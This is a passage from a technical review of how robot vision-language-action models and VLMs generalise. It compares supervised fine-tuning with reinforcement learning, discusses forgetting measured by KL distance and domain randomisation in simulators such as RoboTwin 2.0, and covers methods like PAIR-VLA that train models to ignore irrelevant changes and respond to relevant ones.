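The comparison is not entirely fair to RL, because the SFT models learned from reasoning demonstrations generated by a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had already tuned with RL on each task. The RL runs also started from a brief round of SFT, and some performed poorly. With Llama-3.1-8B, RL solved only 43% of the Sokoban puzzles under training conditions. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the reported tests, which tends to inflate every method's scores.

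There is less evidence that prompt variety explains the robot results. Liu and colleagues used a single sentence template for both methods, and unseen phrasings lowered success by 10.9 points after SFT and by 4.7 after RL. Lack of variety does not explain the much larger gap between the methods on the execution tests, which used familiar wording.

### Staying close to the pre-trained model

Fine-tuning can also damage features that a model learned in pre-training. A robot's VLM may be able to tell a zucchini from a cucumber, but fine-tuning on a thousand carrot demonstrations gives it no training signal to keep that distinction. If fine-tuning overwrites the distinction, the robot may fail when someone asks for the zucchini.

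In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation. They then tested older skills, such as the robot's ability to open and close drawers. Across many combinations of training settings, RL improved the new skill with little loss of the old ones, while SFT caused much greater loss. The RL runs had no explicit KL penalty.

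The best predictor of forgetting was the distance between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, measured on inputs $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

This is convenient because a developer can compute it without knowing which old skills might be at risk.

To see why the methods differ, the researchers built a small task in which a network is given a handwritten digit and can name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, "4", "2" and "0" are all correct. Suppose the starting network gives even digits a total probability of 0.8, of which 0.02 goes to "0". It can become perfectly accurate either by dropping the odd digits and scaling up the even ones in proportion, or by always answering "0". The KL divergence of the new answers from the old, in the direction the usual RL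 penalty uses, is $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$ for the proportional solution and $\log(1/0.02) \approx 3.9$ for always answering "0".

RL tends towards the solution nearer the starting model because it samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. The network rarely answers "0", so RL rarely reinforces it. SFT trains the network to match whatever labels it is given, so if the labels are always "0", the network has to make the larger change. Learning from failures does not seem to be the main reason RL stays close to the starting model, because an RL method that learned only from successes did so too.

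In this small task, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. The researchers also ran SFT on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's answers. This caused even less forgetting than RL, so SFT can preserve old skills well if its targets are close to what the model would already produce.

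Several methods limit the change more directly. LoRA freezes the pre-trained weights and trains small additional matrices. Poyarkov and colleagues cite *Actions as Language* (Hancock et al., 2025), which used LoRA to turn a VLM into a VLA without the large loss of vision-language ability that full fine-tuning often causes. Similar methods for image classifiers predate VLAs. LP-FT trains a new output layer before training the whole network, so that an untrained output layer does not disrupt the existing features. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

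Lu and colleagues also compared LoRA with training all the weights. After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.6% on ImageNet-R with LoRA but 28.4% with all the weights trained. With GRPO, the score fell much less, from 51.4% to 46.7%, as one would expect if RL itself limits how much the model changes. But SFT on medium examples also held up, at 46.8%, so choosing suitable training examples can provide much of the same protection.

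Forgetting and OOD failure are still different problems. Staying close to the original model helps when the test requires something the model could already do, such as recognising a drawing of a dog. It does not explain well why RL succeeded when the simulator moved the carrot partway through an episode, because OpenVLA performed badly on this benchmark before fine-tuning and had little relevant skill to preserve. Even for changed instructions, Lin and colleagues found that keeping SFT close to the base model improved on SFT with bare answers, but less than varying the instructions did.

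### When SFT gets as much data

Most comparisons give both methods the same prompts but give SFT less training data per prompt. A typical GRPO run trains the model on eight attempts at each problem, while SFT uses one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in another text-only study, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks, where RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse outside mathematics.

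The researchers then ran SFT on as many correct solutions to each problem as the RL run had produced, about 39,000 in total. This brought it close to RL on the other benchmarks. When they also matched the total number of attempts, by adding some 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, SFT generalised about as well as RL. The wrong solutions may have helped because they still contained useful steps. In the best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from the RL-tuned model and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. SFT on this mixture generalised better than RL.

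Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets also used the rare methods more often on problems outside mathematics.

However, part of the original gap probably came from answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the RL model scored 45.7% and the model that imitated one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1%, so the imitation model probably failed to give its answers in a form the scorer could parse.

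SFT's best result also depended on RL, which had produced most of the solutions used for training. The advantage therefore lies in the data that RL generates, and another model can acquire it by imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same for forgetting. A network trained to imitate the answers of an RL-trained network retained as much as the RL-trained network did.

For robots, more data of the same kind is not enough. Liu and colleagues trained SFT on up to 64,000 demonstrations, or about 1.26 million steps, but it stopped improving long before that. RL overtook the best SFT model on unseen objects and tables after about 0.4 million steps of practice. A fairer comparison would also train SFT on demonstrations of failed grasps and recoveries, either from people or from the RL-trained robot. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Poyarkov and colleagues tried this.

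"SFT memorises" therefore does not hold as a general rule. On text tasks and image classification, SFT matched or beat RL once its training data included varied instructions, worked reasoning or enough solutions, or excluded hopeless examples. For robots, however, RL handles changes in execution much better than imitation of a planner's clean demonstrations, probably because RL trains in situations those demonstrations never contain.

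## Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation deliberately varies a robot's experience by changing the simulated scene at random, whereas RL varies it through the robot's own mistakes. Simulated practice is cheap and safe, but simulated images and physics never quite match the real ones, so roboticists adopted the method.

### Averaging over random scenes

Let $\xi$ stand for a simulator's settings, such as the colour of the counter, the position of the lamp and the height of the table. The designer chooses a distribution $p(\xi)$ over these settings. In the form given by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, training then minimises

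$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid\xi)}\,\ell\big(f_\phi(x),y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is what the robot observes, $y$ is the correct action, $f_\phi$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss. For the kitchen robot, the simulator would pick a counter, a lamp and a table height, render the scene, compare the model's action with the demonstrated one, and repeat. In RL, the trainer maximises the expected reward over the same distribution. Because the loss is an average, a setting that comes up in 1% of draws has only 1% of the weight, however badly the model does there.

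Image augmentation also adds random variation, but it alters a finished picture. Darkening a photograph of the counter, for example, doesn't change the correct movement. A simulator can vary the scene itself, so raising the counter by 3 cm changes the picture, the shadows and the correct movement together.

Domain adaptation uses data from the setting where the model will be used, for example to make the model represent simulated and real images in the same way. Domain randomisation needs no real data, so researchers describe the resulting transfer as "zero-shot". More realistic rendering is meant to make the simulated scene match the real one. Developers can combine both domain adaptation and realistic rendering with randomisation.

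### Random textures and a real table

Roboticists were randomising simulators by 1997, but Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a neural network could learn from random images alone. They trained it to estimate an object's position on a table from one webcam image, entirely in simulation, using scenes that never looked like a real table. Every surface had a random plain colour, gradient or checked pattern. The lights varied in number and position, up to ten other objects cluttered the table, and the camera moved within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm.

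Tobin and colleagues then tested the network on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes. Its average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, and a robot could use its estimates to grasp objects in clutter. With enough random textures, the network did not need pre-training on real photographs. They reasoned that, after enough variation, the real world might look to the model like "just another variation".

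### Is the real world inside the range?

Jin and colleagues state this premise formally as

$$\text{supp}(p_{\text{real}}) \subseteq \text{supp}(p_{\text{DR}}).$$

Domain randomisation assumes that the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of things it can produce, includes anything the robot will see in reality. This is false for exact images, because no simulator reproduces the pixels of a real camera. The assumption is plausible only for the features that the model uses to choose an action. If the model has learned to ignore surface patterns, for example, it can treat the grain of a real wooden table as another pattern to ignore. A designer cannot tell what the model has learned to ignore from the ranges of the simulator's settings.

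Even if the premise holds, it does not guarantee success. Suppose that no observation is more than $C$ times as probable in reality as in training, that the correct action for each observation is the same in both, and that the loss is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell] \;\leq\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{DR}}[\ell].$$

If one kitchen takes up 1% of the randomised range, with every setting equally likely, $C$ is 100. A robot that fails in 0.5% of training scenes could fail in half of that kitchen's scenes if all its failures fell there. This worst-case bound loosens quickly as designers add factors. If the kitchen covers a tenth of the range on each of five independent factors, $C$ is 100,000. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include the kitchen, but a smaller share of the training scenes will resemble it.

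### Missing factors and excessive ranges

Tobin and colleagues kept the height of the simulated table fixed because they were estimating positions from a single image taken by an uncalibrated camera. This limits where the network can work. If the camera looks down at 45°, an object on a table 3 cm higher appears at the same point in the image as an object 3 cm further away on the original table. The network would misplace it by 3 cm, and training on more random textures would not correct this error.

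A range can also be too wide. Suppose the camera is equally likely to be anywhere up to $a$ centimetres to either side of its usual place, and the model cannot infer the shift from the image. The correct reach then varies by the same amount, and the best guess is the middle of the range, which is wrong by $a/2$ centimetres on average. That is 0.5 cm if the camera can shift by 1 cm, but 5 cm if it can shift by 10 cm, which is enough to miss a carrot. Real images usually contain clues to the shift, such as the position of the robot's own arm, so a good model can avoid much of this error.

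Randomisation can also remove information the robot needs. In the webcam experiment, objects had random colours, so the network could recognise them only by size and shape. A VLA that has to find "the red cup" needs colour, so its designers should vary the cup's colour only if they change the instruction or target to match.

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) describes an early rule that Jakobi proposed in 1997 for setting randomisation ranges. Under this rule, designers should completely randomise aspects of the simulator that have no basis in reality, and only slightly randomise those that do. For example, an arbitrary surface pattern can vary freely, while gravity should stay close to its true value. Some newer methods widen the ranges automatically as the model improves, which makes randomisation a form of curriculum.

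### RoboTwin 2.0

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a widely varied simulator for two-armed robots that covers 50 tasks and five kinds of robot. A language model writes a program for each task, and the simulator runs the program ten times. A VLM monitors the attempts and identifies the step that failed, and the language model then revises the program. Successful programs produce the demonstrations.

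The simulator randomises clutter, background textures, lighting, table height and the wording of instructions. The researchers generated 20 texture images for each of 1,000 descriptions and filtered them with human help, leaving 11,000. They kept lighting within physically plausible limits and excluded clutter that resembled the target object, because an instruction to pick up "the cup" would be ambiguous in a scene with two similar cups.

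Chen and colleagues report that adding a large set of simulated demonstrations to ten real ones improved a VLA's success rate by 367% compared with training on the real ones alone. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 5% to 23% or from 20% to 93%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of randomisation from that of having far more data.

Many models trained without randomisation do badly in randomised scenes. A later paper, *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares models trained only on RoboTwin's clean scenes. π0 succeeds in 46.4% of clean episodes but 16.3% of randomised ones, and FastWAM falls from 71.9% to 6.3%. The paper's own model, NAVA-WAM, falls less, from 88.5% to 73.6%.

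Robustness on this benchmark therefore does not require randomised demonstrations. NAVA-WAM first learns from videos that have no record of the robot's actions, then trains on demonstrations. A version without the video stage still scored 69.7%, so most of the model's robustness comes from other parts of its design.

### Ten thousand trials on a real robot

Jin and colleagues used RoboTwin 2.0 to test which kinds of randomisation help on a real robot. They trained OpenVLA-OFT by imitation on five tasks: clicking a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. Each training setting used 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real data. The model received images from a single forward-facing camera.

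They randomised five factors, at first drawing new values once per episode. Backgrounds came from the library of 11,000 textures, distracting objects varied in number and position, and lights varied in colour, intensity and position. The table height varied by up to 3 cm either way and the camera position by up to 1 cm.

The real-world tests began with a plain white table. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, using three other table surfaces, three lighting arrangements, new objects, or two, four or eight distractors. They also moved the target objects around a grid. The counts in the appendix add up to 1,560 real-world trials for each training setting and well over 10,000 in all.

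The table gives the average success rate over the five tasks, with each task counting equally. The simulated tests used conditions outside the training range.

| Randomised in training | Simulated tests (%) | Real tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| Distractors | 21.8 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 26.0 | 12.9 |
| Background | 27.4 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 32.6 | 20.8 |
| Table height | 38.6 | 26.6 |
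| Height, camera and distractors | 39.6 | 28.4 |
| Height, camera and lighting | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Height, camera and background | 46.2 | 34.2 |
| All five | 52.8 | 37.8 |

Every kind of randomisation helped, and using all five together raised the success rate on real robots about fivefold. The simulated tests ranked the ten settings in the same order as the real tests, but overstated the success rate by 11 to 15 percentage points in every setting. A developer could use such tests to choose between training settings, but not to predict how often a real robot will succeed.

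The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. With all five factors, the robot stacked the bowls in 63.1% of trials but hit the block in only 11.5%. It never hit the block with distractors on the table, even though its training included them. Including a factor in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will cope with it.

The three-factor averages are less certain than the others. In the three corresponding rows, the appendix repeats the bottle task's counts for the bell task, which contradicts the main results. This looks like a copying error, but if the appendix were correct, each of the three averages would be about five points lower.

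### Why random table heights helped so much

Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial variation matters more than variation in appearance. The results for individual test conditions make this more surprising, because random table heights helped even when the test changed only the appearance of the scene:

| Real success (%) | Plain scene | New table surface | New lighting | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
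| No randomisation | 12.5 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Randomising only the tested factor | – | 17.7 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| Randomising only table height | 42.0 | 25.0 | 31.2 | 16.0 |
| Randomising all five | 50.0 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 24.0 |

A model trained with random table heights did better on new table surfaces than one trained with random surfaces. The same was true of lighting and distractors. Yet the list of factors varied in the real-world tests includes neither table height nor camera position.

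One possible explanation is that the real table and camera were never exactly where the simulator placed them. An error of a centimetre or two would matter little for stacking bowls but could ruin an attempt to click a bell. Random heights would have covered this error, as the support premise predicts. The improvement from 12.5% to 42.0% in the plain scene fits this explanation.

Random heights may also have taught the model to judge the table's height from the image, since it can memorise how far to lower the gripper only when the height is fixed. Jin and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, saying that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the model sees and how it moves. Their data fit both explanations. Measuring and correcting the mismatch between the simulated and real tables would help to separate them.

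The ranking of factors may also differ in other setups. Randomising heights might help less if the developer has measured the table and camera precisely, and randomising backgrounds might help more if the robot has to work in many different rooms.

### Combining the factors

Individually, the five factors improved average real-world success by 1.2, 5.7, 8.3, 13.7 and 19.5 points, which adds up to about 48. Together, they improved it by 31 points. Some of the benefits must overlap, so testing factors one at a time does not show how much each will add to a mixture.

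Jin and colleagues also say varying appearance helps further when combined with spatial variation. The evidence is incomplete because they never tested height and camera position together without a third factor. Varying height, camera position and background together scored 34.2%, compared with 26.6% for height alone, but camera position might account for most of that difference. Adding camera position and distractors to height gained only 1.8 points, so either camera position added little or the distractors offset some of its benefit.

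Varying only one factor in each training scene also leaves out combinations of factors. A robot that practises with a dark counter under the usual lamp, and with the usual counter under a yellow lamp, never sees a dark counter under a yellow lamp. Each value is within its range, but the combination is outside the support of the training distribution. Randomising all the factors independently includes such combinations, although 100 demonstrations may contain few of them.

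The real-world tests have the same limitation, since they changed one factor at a time. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xie and colleagues that found most pairs of factors do not compound each other's effects. This finding makes the design reasonable, but a real kitchen can differ from the simulator in many ways at once.

### A new setting in every frame

Drawing new settings at every simulation step worked better than keeping them fixed for an episode. Average real-world success rose from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for backgrounds, but only from 12.9% to 13.7% for lighting. Table height and distractors stayed fixed during each episode because changing them would have disrupted the task.

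Jin and colleagues suggest that changing the background at every step stops the model from fitting one static scene. It also greatly increases variation. If each background lasts a whole episode, 100 demonstrations contain 100 backgrounds, but changing it at every step gives thousands, since the demonstrations average between 85 and 313 steps.

Changing the background several times a second is physically unrealistic, but OpenVLA-OFT chooses its actions from the current image, so it has no information about changes between images. The changes might cause more problems for a model that compares successive images. The study tested this method only with single factors, so it is unclear how much it would help when all five vary.

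### Realistic images still help

The 2017 experiment suggested that crude images would be good enough if they were varied enough. Jin and colleagues tested this by training models with all five factors at each of three levels of realism. The lowest level used no ray tracing, which simulates the paths that light takes through a scene. The middle level used coarse ray tracing, and the highest used finer ray tracing and noise removal.

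Average real-world success, calculated from the counts in the appendix, was 15.2% with low realism, 30.2% with medium and 37.8% with high. The gain of almost eight points from medium to high is substantial, though the researchers call it marginal, and success in the cup task rose from 23% to 41%. Even with every factor randomised, the success rate with low realism was less than half that with high realism. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two experiments differ in task, network and range of textures, but it suggests that a VLA developer should not treat randomisation as a replacement for good rendering.

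Unrealistic physics did less harm than low visual realism. One version reduced gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², cut friction to 0.2% of its normal value and made objects bounce. Training in it still produced a 30.1% success rate. The model may have tolerated these changes because all five tasks are fairly slow and it imitates the arm's movements. Pouring or throwing would probably depend more on the physics.

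### Adding reinforcement learning

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues continued training with GRPO in simulation. The robot received a reward based on completing the task.

| Training | Simulated tests (%) | Real tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT in clean scenes | 18.4 | 5.6 |
| SFT, then RL in clean scenes | 53.4 | 33.4 |
| SFT, then RL in randomised scenes | 70.8 | 42.8 |

RL improved the real-world success rate by almost 28 points without randomisation. This agrees with the earlier finding that practice helps a robot cope with changes in execution, and extends it to a physical robot. But the SFT model was a weak baseline, trained on only 100 demonstrations per task, and it failed every real trial in three of the five tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much RL would add to a well-trained imitation model.

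The 42.8% is also not directly comparable with the 37.8% for imitation with all five factors. For the RL experiment, the researchers replaced the part of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs continuous movements with one that outputs action tokens. They did not train a token-based model by imitation in randomised scenes, so the five-point difference could come from RL, from the tokens or from both.

Combining RL and randomisation gave the best result, and Jin and colleagues describe the two as complementary. But randomisation added 31 points to imitation and only 9 to RL, so their benefits appear to overlap, although the change of output format makes this comparison uncertain too. An RL robot already encounters some variety in its own failed attempts, so randomisation may have less to add.

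### Distorted images for VLMs

A VLM that answers questions about photographs has no simulator to randomise, so its trainers randomise the images instead. This is image augmentation, but like domain randomisation, it averages the training objective over random changes. Training on several prompt templates does the same for text.

*NoisyRollout* (2025) applies domain randomisation during RL. The model makes some attempts from clean images and others from moderately distorted copies, without extra training compute or changes to the RL objective. The experiments used models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 to 6,000 examples. *NoisyRollout* reports the best results among open RL-tuned models across five reasoning and perception benchmarks outside the training domain.

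The distortion may help partly by making the attempts more varied. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time from the clean image and 70% of the time from the distorted one. Eight attempts from the clean image all succeed about 92% of the time, and when they do, GRPO learns nothing from the question. If four of the eight use the distorted image and all eight form one group, they all succeed only about 23% of the time, so easy questions can still contribute to training.

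Changes to a training image must not make its answer wrong. *Revisiting Visual Understanding in Multimodal Reasoning through a Lens of Image Perturbation* (2025) adds altered images to SFT, DPO and GRPO training, and reports that rotation significantly improved performance on geometry problems. Rotating a triangle leaves its angles unchanged, so the original answer remains correct. But if the question is which of two cups is on the left, turning the picture upside down reverses the answer.

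The researchers first observed that language models given only captions sometimes beat multimodal models at visual mathematics. They concluded that multimodal models often extract the right information from an image but fail to use it in their reasoning. Their results, like those of *NoisyRollout*, are mainly about reasoning accuracy, so they are weaker evidence that a VLM will cope with blurred or rotated photographs. Showing that would require testing the model on such photographs.

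### Transfer with little visual randomisation

A model that has already seen a wide variety of images may need less randomisation of this kind. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the tasks, simulators and robots, but report no randomisation of textures, lighting or cameras during training. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open VLM that reasons in text before it answers. Before each move, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons about the task and writes how far to move and turn the gripper. Ordinary control software then works out the joint movements.

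The model was trained entirely by RL, first on LIBERO's single-arm tasks and then on two tasks with a two-armed robot in another simulator, RoboDojo. On a real two-armed robot of a different make, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with 7 for a version trained only on LIBERO and none for the original model. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

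The final model had practised simulated versions of both real tasks, which were picking up a named object and pushing three blocks into line. The 18 successes therefore show transfer to a new robot and to the real world, but not to new kinds of task. There is some evidence of broader transfer in simulation, where success on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 unfamiliar tasks, rose from 5.4% to 37.3%. On the full RoboDojo benchmark, however, the model succeeded in only 21 of 540 episodes, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. In more than two-thirds of the episodes, it failed because it ran out of room for its record of images and reasoning.

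The version trained only on LIBERO also avoided much of the memorisation that LIBERO-PRO exposes. When given an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, it succeeded in 57.4% of episodes, whereas π0.5 nearly always fails this test. But, like many VLAs, it remained sensitive to the arm's starting pose. Changing that pose reduced its success on LIBERO-Plus by 36.5 points, more than any other disturbance.

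Pre-training on a wide range of images may have given this model the visual variety that the webcam network got from random textures. Training on robot tasks had little effect on its existing abilities, changing its average score on nine general benchmarks by only 0.15 points. However, the experiment did not include a version trained with random textures or cameras, so it is unclear whether randomisation would have improved the result.

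The model also does not have to learn some differences between robots from random examples, because the prompt describes each robot's coordinates and cameras, and the control software handles its joints. However, the system is slow, because the model reasons for about 4.3 seconds before each move, even on very fast hardware. When the researchers made the LIBERO-trained version reason less, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%.

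## Which changes a model should ignore and which it should respond to

A simulator might randomise a kitchen by moving a lamp and the cup a robot has to pick up. Moving the lamp changes the shadows across the whole image but not the correct movement. Moving the cup five centimetres changes far fewer pixels, but the gripper has to go to a different place.

Invariance means keeping the same action when a change is irrelevant to the task. Sensitivity means changing the action correctly when the change matters. *One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, defines both for instructions. Let $a^*(x,s)$ be the correct action for instruction $x$ in physical state $s$, let $x^+$ be a rewording that keeps the task, and let $x^-$ be one that changes it. Then

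$$a^*(x,s) = a^*(x^+,s), \qquad a^*(x,s) \neq a^*(x^-,s).$$

The same distinction applies to changes in the scene.

### Random variation comes without labels

Domain randomisation moves both the lamp and the cup without indicating which one the model should respond to. Demonstrations contain some indirect information, since the demonstrated reach follows the cup and not the lamp, but the model has to infer this from scenes in which everything varies at once. RL provides even less information, because the reward depends only on whether the robot got the cup. If the gripper opens wide and the cup never moves more than a centimetre, a robot that always reaches for the same spot earns full reward, even though it ignores the position of the cup as well as the lamp.

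Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already shown that deep image classifiers are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and "too invariant" to relevant ones. Correcting the first fault can worsen the second. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images that altered what human labellers saw in them. Models built to withstand changes of that size kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

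VLAs have both faults too. In *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO tasks. Its success rate fell from 98% to 89% under new lighting, and from 98.5% to 34% when they swapped the target object.

### Five objects in random places

Placing objects more randomly does not necessarily teach a robot to find the right one. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker in front of a simulated arm and named one to grasp. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA, by imitation. The objects' positions varied within small regions in some versions and across the whole 35 × 50 cm workspace in others.

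Each row of the table covers 100 episodes. Every row except "new places" uses the same range of positions in testing as in training, so low scores in those rows are not OOD failures.

| Model and object positions | Grasped the named object (%) | Grasped any object (%) | Ended within 5 cm of the named object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 4 × 6 cm regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, 12 × 16 cm regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
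| SmolVLA, whole workspace, 10,000 demonstrations | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, whole workspace, 100,000 demonstrations | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| π0.5, whole workspace, 100,000 demonstrations | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| SmolVLA, small regions, familiar places | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, small regions, new places | 0 | 31 | 2 |

In the paper's detailed results, SmolVLA's success rate was 2% with 10,000 demonstrations and 1% with 100,000, so ten times as much data made no useful difference. The paper's introduction gives the rate with 100,000 demonstrations as 2%.

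This doesn't rule out that more data could help. The default training run used 3.84 million examples (30,000 steps of 128), while the largest dataset contains about 5 million time steps, so the model did not get through that dataset even once. For π0.5, the researchers also trained only the action-producing part, so its vision and language parts could not adapt.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the models kept their motor skill but lost instruction grounding, the link between a word such as "mug" and the mug in the picture. The evidence for this is weak when objects could be placed anywhere in the workspace, because SmolVLA seldom grasped anything. Even with a single object on the table, and so nothing to choose between, it succeeded in only 15% of episodes, which suggests that its motor skill was poor as well as its grounding.

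The last two rows of the table separate them better. In training, each object appeared in three of five small regions, and the researchers tested it in the other two. The arm still grasped something in 31% of episodes, over half its previous rate, but never ended up holding the named object. Grasping one of the five at random would have produced about six successes in 100 episodes. The arm probably went to where the named object had been in training, much as models in LIBERO-PRO repeated familiar movements when given a meaningless instruction.

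### How PAIR-VLA labels changes

PAIR-VLA, which Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *What to Ignore, What to React*, tells the model during RL which changes matter. The robot has to put an object on a plate while ignoring other objects. For each camera image $o$, the method builds two altered versions:

1. The task-preserving view $o^{\text{pres}}$ keeps the pixels showing the robot, the target object and the plate. It replaces everything else with an empty background from another scene, which removes the distracting objects and changes the table. The simulator supplies an exact mask of which pixels to keep.
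2. The task-altering view $o^{\text{alt}}$ shows the same scene after the simulator has shifted and rotated the target object by random amounts.

The robot acts only on the original image. The two views enter through KL terms added to the PPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o^{\text{pres}})\big) - \beta\,\min\Big(c,\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o^{\text{alt}})\big)\Big).$$

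The $\alpha$ term, for invariance, penalises the model for choosing different actions when only the background changes, and the $\beta$ term, for sensitivity, rewards it for doing so when the target moves. Training treats the action distribution for each altered view as fixed.

The cap $c$ is necessary because KL divergence has no upper limit. Without it, the model could keep lowering the loss by making its actions ever more different, whether or not they put the object on the plate. Once the divergence reaches $c$, the term stops affecting training. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $d$ apart, the divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the cap of 0.08 used for π0.5 would correspond to means only $0.4\sigma$ apart.

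The sensitivity term rewards any difference, whether or not it is the right one. If the cup moves left, reaching further right satisfies the term as well as reaching left does, so the task reward has to supply the direction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) shows that a difference alone is not enough. Changing the instruction altered the intermediate action predictions inside robot models, but the robots still mostly went for the original target.

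Liu, You and colleagues measured success at both the old and new tasks for BAS-VLA, their method, which adds a small learned correction to a frozen VLA's actions. In one object-swap test, success at the old task fell to zero, but this could simply mean that the arm moved incorrectly. Across four object swaps, success at the new task rose from 2.3% to 68.5%, which is much better evidence that the model responds to the change.

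### What each term contributes

Peng and colleagues compared PAIR-VLA with ordinary PPO, starting both from the same SFT model. The table shows averages over three runs of 128 episodes per test. The target test places the object outside the training area, and the clutter test uses two to eight distracting objects instead of one, half of them new.

| Success (%) | New table | New lighting | New target position | More clutter | Mean |
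|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, PPO | 87.0 | 72.1 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
| OpenVLA, PAIR-VLA | 94.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| π0.5, PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| π0.5, invariance term only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| π0.5, sensitivity term only | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| π0.5, PAIR-VLA | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

The average gains are 9.10 percentage points for OpenVLA and 16.62 for π0.5. The lighting result is the most interesting, because the lights stayed fixed throughout training and neither altered view changed them. Learning to ignore the background seems to have made the model less dependent on appearance in general.

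Most of the gain comes from the invariance term. The paper describes the sensitivity term's own effect as small but consistent, yet with that term alone, success on new target positions fell by about three points, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding the sensitivity term to the invariance term raised success by about seven points with new tables and new lighting, but by only 1.5 points with new target positions, the change the sensitivity term was designed for. This may be because a model can satisfy the invariance term by responding less to every image, which the sensitivity term discourages.

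The experiments don't include PPO trained directly on the altered images without the KL terms, so some of the benefit may come from training on more varied images. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, ran this kind of control on a different robot model, which predicts future images as well as actions. They trained two versions on the same pairs of camera views, but penalised only one for choosing different actions in the two views. The penalty raised success by 12.2 points on camera angles beyond the trained range and did not help on untrained angles within it. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern with PAIR-VLA when they varied the camera. It matched PPO at the trained angles of up to 20°, but at 28° it succeeded in 32.9% of episodes, against 20.6% for PPO.

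All of PAIR-VLA's results come from one simulated task. On a real robot, developers would have to estimate the masks with a segmentation model, which Peng and colleagues suggested but did not test. The task-altering view would be harder to produce, because nobody can move a real cup at every training step and photograph the otherwise unchanged scene.

### Charts with and without the evidence

PAIR-VLA drew on BiPS (bi-directional perceptual shaping), an earlier method for VLMs that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *See Less, See Right*. BiPS trains on questions about charts. A language model edits the code that draws each chart, producing one version with only the parts needed for the answer and another without the crucial evidence. A KL term pulls the VLM's responses to the original chart towards its responses to the first version. A capped KL term pushes them away from its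 responses to the second, which discourages answering from the text alone.

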